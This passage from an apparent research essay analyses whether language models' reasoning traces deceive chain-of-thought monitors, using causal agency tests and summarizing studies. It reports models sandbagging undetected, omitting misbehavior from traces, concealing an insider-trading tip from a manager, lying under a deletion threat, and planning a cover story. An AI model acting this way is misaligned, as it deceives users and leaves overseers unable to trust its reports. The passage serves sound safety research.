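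3. Restore *V*'s effects and cut those of *W* instead. If *V* still adapts to changes in *W*, the agent values *W* for its own sake.

If *V* adapts in the first step, stops in the second and still adapts in the third, then *V* is a decision and *W* is a utility. For the mouse, the choice of direction is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and position is neither. The mouse adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is, but only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

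### Testing the coding model's trace

In the test-patching example, *V* is the trace and *W* is the monitor's verdict. The table gives the model's average score under four monitor rules, using the original scoring of 2 for a pass and 1 for a natural trace.

| Model's policy | Pass ordinary, flag candid | Pass candid, flag ordinary | Pass everything | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
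| Honesty | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Always candid | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

(A model could also write candid traces about fixes and ordinary ones about patches, but that is never its best policy.)

For the first step, the researcher reverses the monitor's rule, so that the monitor passes candid traces and flags ordinary ones. Always writing the ordinary trace now earns only 0.9. The best policy changes with the rule, and is now to write that every program games the tests, including the nine in ten that don't.

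The last two columns begin the second step, because the verdict there no longer depends on the trace. The honest policy scores highest in both, so changing the monitor from passing everything to flagging everything has no effect on what the model writes. To cut all of the trace's effects, the researcher must also remove the extra point for a natural trace. Every policy then scores the same, but Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent settles ties in a fixed order, so the trace still doesn't change when the monitor's rule does. This shows that the model was adapting its trace because of what the trace could achieve.

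In the third step, the researcher restores the trace's effects but stops rewarding a pass. The model then becomes honest under any monitor rule, because the extra point is the only reward left. The pass was therefore only a means to a higher score. The trace is a decision, the score is a utility, and the verdict is a means by which the trace affects the score.

A trace that serves only the answer changes when the grader starts rewarding different answers, but not when the monitor's rule is reversed. It is still a decision, but it is not aimed at the monitor. If the ordinary trace is a fixed habit, it stays the same under every rule in the table, and the test gives no reason to call it a decision.

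Aiming a trace at the monitor is necessary for deceiving the monitor but not sufficient. If the monitor passes everything, the same coding model writes honest traces and deceives nobody. Its trace is still a decision, because the model would adapt if the monitor became stricter. Whether a particular ordinary trace is deceptive depends on the further conditions about intention and belief.

The researcher can find that the trace is a decision without observing the model's score. According to Kenton and colleagues, the graph only has to include the utility or some variable on the way to it, such as the verdict. But their procedure can then label a variable as a decision when it isn't one. Their proof that the procedure recovers the correct graph needs stronger assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every intervention. Language models don't always do that, so a trace may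 stay the same only because the model failed to work out what the new rule implied.

### Frozen weights and the training process

The test assumes that the model can learn about a new monitor. Kenton and colleagues point out that many systems can't. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

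Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally doesn't adapt to a change in what its actions achieve, though retraining would produce a different policy. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

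If the coding model's weights are frozen and it has no information about its monitor, reversing the monitor's rule won't change its traces. Retraining the model with the new monitor's verdict in the reward should change them. On this view, the training process is the agent that writes for the monitor, but only when training rewards passing the monitor (called training against a monitor). If the grader receives neither the traces nor the verdicts, retraining won't adapt the traces to the monitor's rule either, and no part of the system is an agent writing for the monitor.

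This is awkward for anyone who wants to accuse the model of deception. The training process usually belongs to the developer that runs the monitor, so the developer would be both deceiver and deceived. It is also odd to ask whether a training process believes that a particular program is a real fix. Someone could reply that the training process and the trained model form one agent, just as the parts of a reinforcement-learning system can count as one agent or two depending on how finely the graph divides them. The model's traces would then be that agent's behavior, and the behavioral definition of belief could apply to them.

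Treating the training process as the agent does suggest a remedy. If the reward has shaped misleading traces, the developer can remove the verdict from the reward and retrain. On this view, punishing or instructing the finished model would be futile because the model is not the agent.

### Adapting within the context

A developer can tell a language model about the monitor, though, which isn't possible with a thermostat. Ward and colleagues rely on this when they apply their behavioral definition of intention to GPT-4. They represent an adaptive agent as a function that takes a change in the environment and returns a policy, and they argue that GPT-4 is roughly such a function because it adjusts to what it reads in the prompt across many tasks. In one trial, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and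 not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, even though its weights hadn't changed.

Even frozen policies in simple games can differ in this respect. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right ran there even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, while an agent trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was. Neither agent's weights changed during play, but the second had learned a policy that takes the coin's position into account because that position varied during training.

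By analogy, a language model trained under many kinds of oversight might have learned to take the monitor into account. If its traces change with the consequences of being read, over a wide range of monitors and descriptions, then the model is choosing them for those consequences in the sense that the test requires. How wide the range has to be is a matter of judgment. Such a model may still follow one fixed rule from context to text and merely observe which monitor it faces, as a thermostat would if it had a sensor for the direction of the heater, but this seems to matter little to a charge of deception. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition attributes intentions to almost anything that adapts, and they think it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

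Some evidence suggests that models take monitors into account. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that Haskins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models only on documents describing a monitor, and that the models learned to leave their misbehavior out of their traces. Since the training consisted of documents, a reward for passing can't explain the change. The models may have inferred what a monitor would do with a candid trace, or they may have picked up a habit that the documents associate with being monitored. Fine-tuning on documents about a monitor whose flags have no consequences would help separate these explanations, because only the habit should persist. The same paper cites work by Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), in which some models could hide a side task from a monitor when prompts put them under enough pressure. This shows that models can adapt their traces under pressure,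 but not that they do so unprompted.

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the hidden traces of six reasoning models with the reasoning they write in their visible output. In one set of experiments, the models tried to sandbag (do worse on a task than they could) without a monitor noticing. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output and 8% of the time when it reasoned in its hidden trace. Such gaps arose mainly because the models selectively left statements of their intentions out of the visible reasoning.

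The gap of 39 percentage points suggests that Sonnet 4 had much less control over its trace than over its visible text. It doesn't measure the effect of awareness, because the model knew about the monitoring in both conditions. If the model had chosen its trace as freely as its visible text, the two rates should have been closer, so treating the trace as a decision aimed at the monitor seems to describe Sonnet 4 only weakly. It may describe newer models better, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its trace better than its predecessor did.

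### When an added sentence changes the trace

Telling a model about a monitor adds words to its context, and those words can change its behavior for reasons unrelated to the monitor. In Ward and colleagues' C-4 trial, for example, GPT-4 may have refused the translation only because the added sentence named C-4.

This trial completes only the first step of the adaptation test. The researchers changed something, and the behavior changed with it. The second step would be to remove the translation's effects, for example by telling GPT-4 that nobody will ever see the translation. If GPT-4 still refused whenever the prompt mentioned C-4, and translated whenever it didn't, the refusal would be a response to the word rather than to anything the translation might cause.

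A study of monitoring could use the same control. Researchers could tell the model in one group of prompts that a monitor reads the trace and can block the answer, and in another that a monitor reads the trace but its flags go to a log that nobody opens. Both groups mention a monitor, so a model that only becomes more guarded when a monitor is mentioned should write similar traces in both. A model that writes its trace to influence the monitor's verdict should hide its patches more often when the monitor can block the answer.

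This control is still imperfect because the sentence about the log is itself an addition, and the model may not believe it or may take it as a hint that someone is testing it. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a change in the trace, since a model's wording varies with small details of the prompt. Ward and colleagues counted a response as different only if its meaning had changed, which is easier to judge for a one-line reply than for a trace several pages long.

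Changing the reward itself would avoid the problem of wording. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same prompts with different monitors, never mention either monitor, and compare the traces. But any difference would show only that the training process had adapted to the monitor, not whether the finished model could do so on its own.

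## The trace as an observation the model gives itself

A reasoning model takes its own trace as input. Reinforcement-learning researchers studied agents of this kind long before language models wrote traces, because an agent with no memory can compensate by leaving itself notes.

### An agent with an external memory

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give an agent a few bits that it can set and clear. The agent's policy is memoryless, meaning it responds only to its current input, but that input includes the bits. They compare this to writing a grocery list, or leaving a book by the door so as not to forget it.

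In one of their test problems, a cart must drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, and earns a reward when it returns. The cart can observe its location but not whether it is carrying a load. In the simplest version, there is one location between the two points. In this description, the unloading point is on the left and the loading point is on the right.

In the middle, a memoryless policy has to treat the cart's outward and return trips alike. If the cart always goes right from there, it never gets home, and if it always goes left, it never reaches the load. Flipping a fair coin there lets it complete the round trip, but in eight moves on average instead of the four it should take.

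One bit solves the problem.

| What the cart sees | Bit it reads | Move | Bit it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading point | either | right | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | right | 1 |
| Loading point | either | left | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | left | 0 |

The table assumes that the cart can write the bit and move in the same step. Peshkin and colleagues usually make writing a separate action instead, because combining the two doubles the number of possible actions with every added bit. The round trip then takes six steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward at the end is worth 0.59 instead of 0.73, so they suggest not discounting the steps spent on writing. A separate writing step is close to what Hanna and Corrado call a thought action.

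### From bits to tokens

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an external memory as ⟨*M*, *W*, Γ, *η*⟩. *M* is the set of possible memory states, and *W* is the set of writing actions. Γ gives the probability of each next memory state, given the current one, the writing action and what has just happened in the environment. *η* gives the probabilities of the initial memory state. At step *t* the agent receives a pair ⟨*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ⟩, an observation and a memory state, and selects a pair ⟨*a*ₜ, *w*ₜ⟩, an ordinary action and a writing action.

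A reasoning trace fits this definition fairly well. *M* is the set of possible texts, *W* is the vocabulary, Γ appends the chosen token to the text, and *η* starts with an empty trace. The network with its frozen weights is the memoryless policy. The cart's memory has two states, while a trace of just two tokens has 2.5 billion possible states if the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens.

The cart's bit replaces an observation the cart would otherwise lose, but a language model's prompt normally stays in its context, so its trace mostly stores the results of reasoning. The cart can also overwrite its bit, whereas a language model can only add to its trace. If the model corrects a claim, later steps still receive the original claim along with the correction.

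In this framework, each token is a decision, *w*ₜ, when the model writes it and part of an observation, *m*ₜ₊₁, when the model reads it. A graph with one variable for each token would show every token as a square, with dotted arrows to all the later ones. Drawing the whole trace as a single circle omits the model's decisions about what to write. This drawing is accurate if someone else wrote the text, or if the model would write the same text whatever it led to. The adaptation test checks the second condition.

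Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a sufficiently expressive memory lets a memoryless policy do as well as one that remembers everything. They also show how such a memory can go wrong. In one of their problems, an agent on a grid wants to reach a cookie, but an invisible force pulls it down, so an upward move takes it downward with probability 0.9. Pressing a button turns the force off. The agent can use a memory bit to record whether the force is on, but it can also record "off" before pressing the button. It would then read its own false record and head straight for the cookie.

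When given a free bit, two standard learning algorithms failed to solve this problem consistently. They did much better with a memory that let the agent choose whether to save its current observation but not what the record said. A trace is more like the free bit, because a model can write that tests passed without having run them. The output of an external tool is more like the restricted memory, because the model decides whether to call the tool but doesn't write the result.

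### Self-delusion

The agent with the false bit goes wrong because its record is false. A model trained to predict text can go wrong even when its record of its own action is accurate, because it may treat that action as evidence about the world.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a farmer's sprinkler to introduce the distinction behind this error. How long the sprinkler runs depends on the season. A farmer who finds it running can infer something about the season, but a farmer who has just turned it on by hand can't. Statisticians call the first case conditioning on the sprinkler and the second intervening on it, and write the intervention as do(sprinkler on).

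*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this to models that learn by predicting an expert. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't mention that the expert knew. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

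Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's choices, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1:

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1.

If it treats the choice as its own intervention, it learns nothing about where the prize is:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The second answer is correct. A model that uses the first assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

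Self-delusion can also distort what a model learns from later evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose a model that has learned to imitate this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It should now think arm 3 less likely to be the best, and if it treats the pull as its own act, the probability falls from 0.20 to

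0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33.

When the model treats its own pulls as evidence, it becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed, because the pull counts for more than the loss. Ortega and colleagues compared this method with treating the pulls as interventions, simulating three runs of twenty pulls with each. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when it treated its pulls as evidence. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

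The error disappears if the model has the information the expert had. If the model's input includes the location of the prize, its own choice provides no further information, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the available observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### False sentences in a trace

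Writers usually know things that they don't put on the page. A language model learns to infer those things from their text, and it may do the same with text it wrote itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step the name is in the model's context, where it looks as if it were written by someone who had checked, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

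This can happen often in a coding trace. Suppose programmers who write "the tests pass" are right 95% of the time, because most of them have run the tests. A model writes the same sentence without running the tests, and it is right 60% of the time. If the model treats the sentence as a programmer's report in later steps, it will rely on it far too much and may never run the tests, which would have exposed a mistake. It may also write further sentences that assume the tests pass, which then look like additional evidence that they do.

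Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes this kind of error in the limit, and find the expected improvement in small models playing simple games. The new training data shows what happens after the model's uninformed guesses as well as after the expert's informed choices. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model's own traces probably has a similar effect, at least where training reveals whether the model's claims were true. A coding model whose tests often fail after it has said they pass could learn to give that statement less weight. It would not learn to do the same with its claims about who wrote a paper if training never checked them.

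A pure case of self-delusion isn't deception. Two of the three conditions in Sahbane and colleagues' definition could hold, since the later steps act on a false belief that the step that wrote the guess may not have shared. The third fails because the model didn't write "Maxwell" in order to cause those later decisions. It wrote "Maxwell" because a name was likely to come next, and would have done so whatever the later steps did with the name.

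Reinforcement learning makes this less clear because it can select a sentence for its effect on later steps. Suppose the reward penalizes long traces, and the model learns to write "I have already checked this" because the sentence makes it stop checking. In the formal sense, the model intends to cause that later decision by writing the sentence, and the definition doesn't require it to intend the false belief as well. Whether the model has deceived itself then depends on whether the step that writes the sentence and the later step that reads it count as different agents.

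### Whether one step can deceive another

People sometimes do something similar by setting a clock ten minutes fast so they leave on time. This works only while they forget the clock is fast or don't bother to subtract the ten minutes.

A language model can't forget in this way while its context is intact. The weights are the same at every step, and each step receives everything the earlier steps received, plus the tokens written since. Those tokens include the results of the random draws, so an earlier step has no private information.

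This changes if something alters the context between the two steps. Software that runs a long task may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, and a person can edit the trace. A later step may also fail to use information it has. If a line of code forty pages back shows that the program only games the tests, and the model answers as though it had seen a real fix, then by the behavioral definition it falsely believes the code is a fix. But the earlier step hid nothing, and a model that made better use of the same context would not have made the mistake.

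Deception also usually requires a difference in aims. Training on a single reward gives every step the same aim. A developer could create different aims by training one model to write traces and another to answer, or by rewarding the trace and the answer separately. Kenton and colleagues analyze a common design in which one component (the actor) chooses whatever a second (the critic) rates most highly, while the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. They count these as two agents because each optimizes something different.

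Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns decisions to agents by looking at which utilities the decisions serve. It assigns two successive decisions that share a single utility to one agent, which seems right for two steps of one model. But in an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility that only the human knows, and the robot has to work it out from what the human does. The algorithm assigns all of their decisions to one agent too, which Kenton and colleagues say is incorrect. A shared utility is therefore not enough to show that two steps belong to one agent.

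As a possible remedy, Kenton and colleagues suggest a condition called sufficient recall. It uses a graph in which an arrow runs from one decision rule to another whenever the best choice of the second depends on the first. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rules never form a loop. The human and the robot would lack sufficient recall if we treated them as one agent, because the robot can't interpret the human's move without knowing how the human chooses moves, and the human's best move depends on how the robot will interpret it.

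Kenton and colleagues don't apply this condition to traces, but it would give a sensible answer there. If the context is complete, the answering step has all the information the earlier steps had. Its best answer depends on that information and not on the rule the earlier steps followed in writing, so there is no loop, and the steps can count as one agent. If someone removes part of the context, the answering step has to interpret what is left, much as the robot interprets the human, and the loop appears. Removing context would then create both a second agent and the ignorance this agent needs to be deceived.

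### The answering step as the reader

In an adapted version of the test-patching example, the answering step takes the monitor's place. The odds of a patch are unchanged, and the kind of code is available to the writing step when it chooses the trace. The answering step then tells the user either that the program is fixed or that it isn't.

If the two steps have the same objective, both score 1 for a correct report and 0 otherwise. If their objectives differ, the answering step is scored the same way, but the writing step scores as the coding model did before, with 2 for a report that the program is fixed and 1 for a natural trace. The code may still be in the context, or software may have removed it. If it has been removed, the answering step reports a fix after an ordinary trace and no fix after a candid one.

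| Case | Always ordinary | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective, code in context | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same objective, code removed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Different objectives, code in context | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Different objectives, code removed | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The table shows the writing step's average scores. Bluffing raises its score only in the last row, which is the original game with a new reader. There, the writing step deceives the answering step about every patch. In the third row, the writing step would gain from a false report, but the answering step has access to the code, so the trace doesn't affect the report and an honest trace scores as well as a bluff.

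In the second row, the answering step depends entirely on the trace, but the writing step has no incentive to mislead it. A writing step that habitually produced ordinary traces would still cause a false report about every patch. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it wouldn't intend those reports. Honesty scores higher even with no outcome guaranteed, so their minimality condition rules out the intention.

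An agent that relies on summaries of its earlier work could come close to the last row. If a separate model writes the summaries and is rewarded in training for something other than accuracy, it may describe a patch as a fix when the agent can no longer see the code. A developer can prevent this by keeping the original text available to the agent.

The first row offers the user only limited reassurance. Suppose the shared objective is the user's approval instead of a correct report. The answering step can see that the code is a patch but may report a fix anyway. The model as a whole may then have deceived the user, even though no step has deceived another.

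### Inserting text into a trace

Researchers can make a trace into a genuine observation by writing part of it themselves. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose fifty questions whose answers almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's trace with an instruction to leave that item out, and the model continued from there. Some of these hints included a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others included an extreme one, hatred of humans.

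The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. A language model classified the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 93.6% of 500 sampled answers.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Disclosed, extreme hint | Disclosed, plausible hint |
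|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first three columns show that the models' answers responded strongly to text the models had not chosen. We would expect this if the trace works as an observation, though a decision that feeds into the answer would have the same effect. Answers may depend less on traces that the models write themselves, because the inserted sentence was a blunt order to do something unusual.

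The experiment doesn't test for self-delusion either, because the hints were orders, and a model can follow an order without believing anything false. Researchers could test for it more directly by inserting a false statement of fact into the trace, such as a claim that the tests have passed, especially if they also put the same claim in the user's message and compared how often the model checked it in each case.

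In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues varied the placement of one hint, which told the model to omit Abraham Lincoln from a list of presidents. When the hint was in the user's message, the model attributed it to the user, even though it was worded as the model's own decision. When the same words were in the trace, the model continued them in the first person. The model seems to have attributed the text based on its position, so it had no way to recognize text inserted into the trace as someone else's.

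The low disclosure rates are harder to interpret because the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of when the follow-up question was asked. In one, it came only after answers that left the item out. In the other, it came after all 30,000 answers with a hint. If the second description is right, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission it hadn't made, and its disclosure rate among the answers that a plausible hint changed could be as high as 63% instead of 35.3%. The rates for extreme hints would stay below 20% for all three models.

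In the follow-up case studies, Hao and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 that the user couldn't see its thinking section without permission. Some of the resulting traces look incriminating. In one, the model recalled its hostile reason for omitting Einstein, planned a more respectable explanation and added that "the user must never know". It may have been playing the part that the privacy instruction and the hint had set up.

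In that trace, at least, the step that made the omission had not deceived the step that explained it, because the explaining step could recall the hint. The false explanation went to the user in an answer that was plainly the model's decision. To find out whether the model intended to mislead, researchers would have to vary what the user could do with the explanation and see whether the explanation changed.

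## The trace as internal computation

A reasoning trace may be a step in a language model's calculation of an answer rather than a message to anyone. It would then resemble the small 4 that a child writes above the next column when multiplying 47 by 6 on paper. The child needs the 4 for the next step and would write it even if no teacher were going to see it.

A graph drawn this way has one decision, the answer, and the trace is part of the step from the prompt to that decision. The trace can still be useful, and training may have favored tokens that lead to good answers. Each of those tokens would be an action in a thought MDP, but here they are all parts of a single decision, just as most people would consider the carried 4 part of the multiplication, not a separate choice.

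### Tokens and activations

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) develops this view with an analogy. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down results without the mental steps behind them, and they might use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

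A language model's activations correspond to the solver's memory. Only the tokens carry the work forward, so Levy and colleagues call the trace the model's state, meaning the information a process needs to continue.

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while the activations that produce it consist of thousands of numbers. Most of what the network computes at each step therefore never appears in the text. Different computations can also produce the same token, so a reader can't infer the computation from the text with any certainty.

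Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program finds each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to compute the sixth:

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42.

The list contains the five numbers but not the rule for combining them. A second program could add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work equally well. Someone who assumed the program was calculating with those numbers would be wrong, but it would be strange to accuse the program of deceiving them.

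A language model's trace is usually much easier to read than this. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human text may push models to store their state in words whose ordinary meaning matches that state, though they leave this as an open question. If they are right, a monitor can learn a great deal from a trace even though the model didn't write it for the monitor.

Some experimental designs, such as Coconut and CODI, replace the written trace with a series of internal steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) model each of these steps as a variable in a causal graph and change it to see how the answer responds. Treating the reasoning as internal state suits these systems well, because their reasoning contains no words for a monitor to misread.

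### When a monitor misreads a state

In the test-patching example, suppose the coding model's only decision is what it tells the user at the end. The monitor still sees only the trace. The path theorem implies that the model cannot have intended the monitor to pass the patch, because no chain of arrows runs from the model's report to the monitor's decision. If the monitor reads an ordinary trace and passes the patch, the model has not deceived it, even though the monitor has a false belief from misreading the model's internal state.

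Similarly, a poker player's pulse may race from too much coffee, and an opponent may take it for a sign of a bluff. The opponent may lose money, but the player has not deceived anyone with the pulse.

The report to the user is different because it can affect the model's score through the user's decision. Suppose the model says it has fixed the fault, the user installs the code, and the score depends on the installation. If the model lies only because the lie gets the code installed, it has deceived the user. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that reads the report as well as the trace. An investigator who accepts the internal-state view would therefore look for deception in the model's answers and tool commands, and use the trace as evidence of how the model reached them.

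Treating the trace as internal state assumes that the monitor has no effect on what the model writes. That assumption fails if training has rewarded traces for passing the monitor, or if the model changes its trace when a prompt describes a different monitor. Such a trace is more like a signal that the model has learned to control. The adaptation test can detect this, so treating the trace as internal state before running the test presupposes that the model is not deceiving the monitor.

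### From token history to selected token

Shkolnikov describes the production of a token as a causal sequence. The token history, which includes the trace, determines the model's state, meaning the condition of the network at a given point. The state determines the scores of the possible next tokens, and a selection rule then picks one token, which is added to the history.

He uses this sequence to identify four errors in research on deception.

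| Error | What the researcher finds | What this does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason | That the choice or reason existed before the question |
| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer | That its scores favored that answer |
| Utility misattribution | The scores favor a false answer | That the advantage of misleading someone contributed to this |
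| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads when misleading pays | That the strategy or objective originated in the model |

Shkolnikov tested for each error in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose scores he could read before they sampled any token.

In the first experiment, Shkolnikov gave the model a prompt that listed ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly, and he filled in the reply "DONE" in advance. Every run had the same transcript at this point and therefore the same state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he asked which option the model had chosen, its answers ranged over all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In another version, he sampled a choice from the model and added it to the transcript. The model's later preference matched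 that choice in about 99% of cases.

The same caution applies if a coding model writes, halfway through a trace, that it had planned from the start to patch the tests. That sentence doesn't show that the plan existed at the start, though later steps will probably follow the stated plan once it is in the history. Shkolnikov's argument excludes only hidden choices that differ between runs with the same text, so a model could still favor patching in every run before it writes anything.

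In the second experiment, Gemma and Qwen answered questions about a twenty-line equipment log, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. The sampling settings often removed the less likely answer before sampling. The false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one in five sampled answers was false. Some false answers were sampled even though the true answer had the higher score. If a false sentence were sampled this way in a trace, later steps would build on it.

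However, scores that favor the truth don't rule out a deliberate strategy. A good poker player may bluff with only a small fraction of weak hands. The honest play is then more likely on any weak hand, but every bluff is still an attempt to mislead. A model could mislead its monitor at a low rate in the same way. To distinguish this from noise, a researcher would have to check whether the rate changes with how much the model can gain by misleading.

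The third experiment did something close to that. Shkolnikov rebuilt a scenario by Scheurer and colleagues in which a simulated trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger, buys shares and then answers questions from its manager, Amy. He measured how strongly each model favored concealing the tip. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when he told the model that Amy knew nothing about the origin of the trade than when he told it that she already knew. Alpha's report to Amy did not affect its gains in this comparison.

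Those averages depend heavily on the wording of the question. The differences were 59 and 25 points when answering "yes" meant admitting the tip, but 8 points and 1 point when answering "no" did. A follow-up on how the recipient's beliefs produce the effect was inconclusive.

Shkolnikov also told Alpha to maximize quarterly returns. On questions where "yes" was the admission, this instruction increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The instruction seems to have done more than give the models a goal to pursue, but the comparison is exploratory because the models did not do well enough on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs.

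Shkolnikov ran a fourth experiment, which was not preregistered, to test where the strategy came from. One prompt gave Alpha an objective and a compliance rule that made concealment advantageous. Another added the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. This addition raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

When the models reasoned in writing first, about 87% of their traces stated the eventual answer before the final question, so the measurement partly showed whether a model's final answer matched the one already in its trace. Shkolnikov cut each trace before the first sentence that committed to an answer, and the gap was still 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. Giving a model a reason to deceive was therefore not equivalent to telling it how to deceive. When the prompt didn't supply a strategy, the models may have used one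 learned from their training data.

The third experiment supports treating a model's answer as a decision aimed at its reader, because the preference for concealment depended on what the reader knew. The experiment measured answers to direct questions, so it doesn't show whether a trace would change in the same way if the monitor already knew about the patch.

### Plans written in the trace

Other researchers treat the trace as a report of the model's reasons. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, count an answer as strategic deception if, in the trace, the model acknowledges the truth, says it is deliberately choosing to depart from it and explains how this serves the goal. They gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B factual statements and told it that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth. It lied at least 60% of the time in every category of statement.

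They then extracted a direction in the model's activations that distinguished prompts with the threat from prompts without it. A detector based on this direction reached 89% accuracy, but it may partly have been detecting the threat rather than lying, because the model told few or no deliberate lies without the threat. Pushing the activations along the same direction raised the model's rate of lying from zero to 40% under a prompt that merely permitted lying.

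In one trace from that test, the model recalled that Nestlé is based in Switzerland, decided that the user wanted a lie and concluded that it had to give one. This meets Wang and colleagues' criterion, but it also shows the difficulty that Shkolnikov calls emergence misattribution, because the prompt had mentioned lying as an option and the model took that as a request.

The criterion works only if the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. Wang and colleagues found that after they altered the activations, the model sometimes settled on the honest answer in its trace and then gave the false one. A monitor looking for an explicit plan to lie would miss these cases, as well as the coding model that always writes the ordinary trace. The criterion is better suited to deception of the user than of the monitor, because a model that wrote its plan to deceive the monitor in a trace the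 monitor could read would reveal the plan.

On the internal-state view, a written plan to deceive is still strong evidence of deception. The plan is in the token history when the model answers, so it can help produce a false answer even if it misdescribes the model's reasons for writing it. The absence of a written plan is weaker evidence against deception, because a model may be able to plan in its activations.

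### Reasoning that has to appear in the trace

How much of a task a model can do in its activations depends on how hard the task is. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated and extended an experiment on this by Emmons and colleagues (2025). Emmons and colleagues distinguish two roles for a trace. If the model can settle its answer without the trace, the trace may be a rationalization and need not include the real reason. If the task needs more computation than the model can do before it writes its next token, the model has to write down some of the steps, which makes the trace harder to fake.

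To test this, researchers take difficult science questions and add hints that point to a wrong answer. A simple hint gives the answer outright in a block of metadata. A complex hint gives a small puzzle that the model must solve to follow the hint, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to option C.

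Emmons and colleagues had tested only Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models from six families, each on sixty questions it could normally answer. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and they often did so without acknowledging the hint. The rate at which a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, minus the rate at which it chose the same option without a hint, ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

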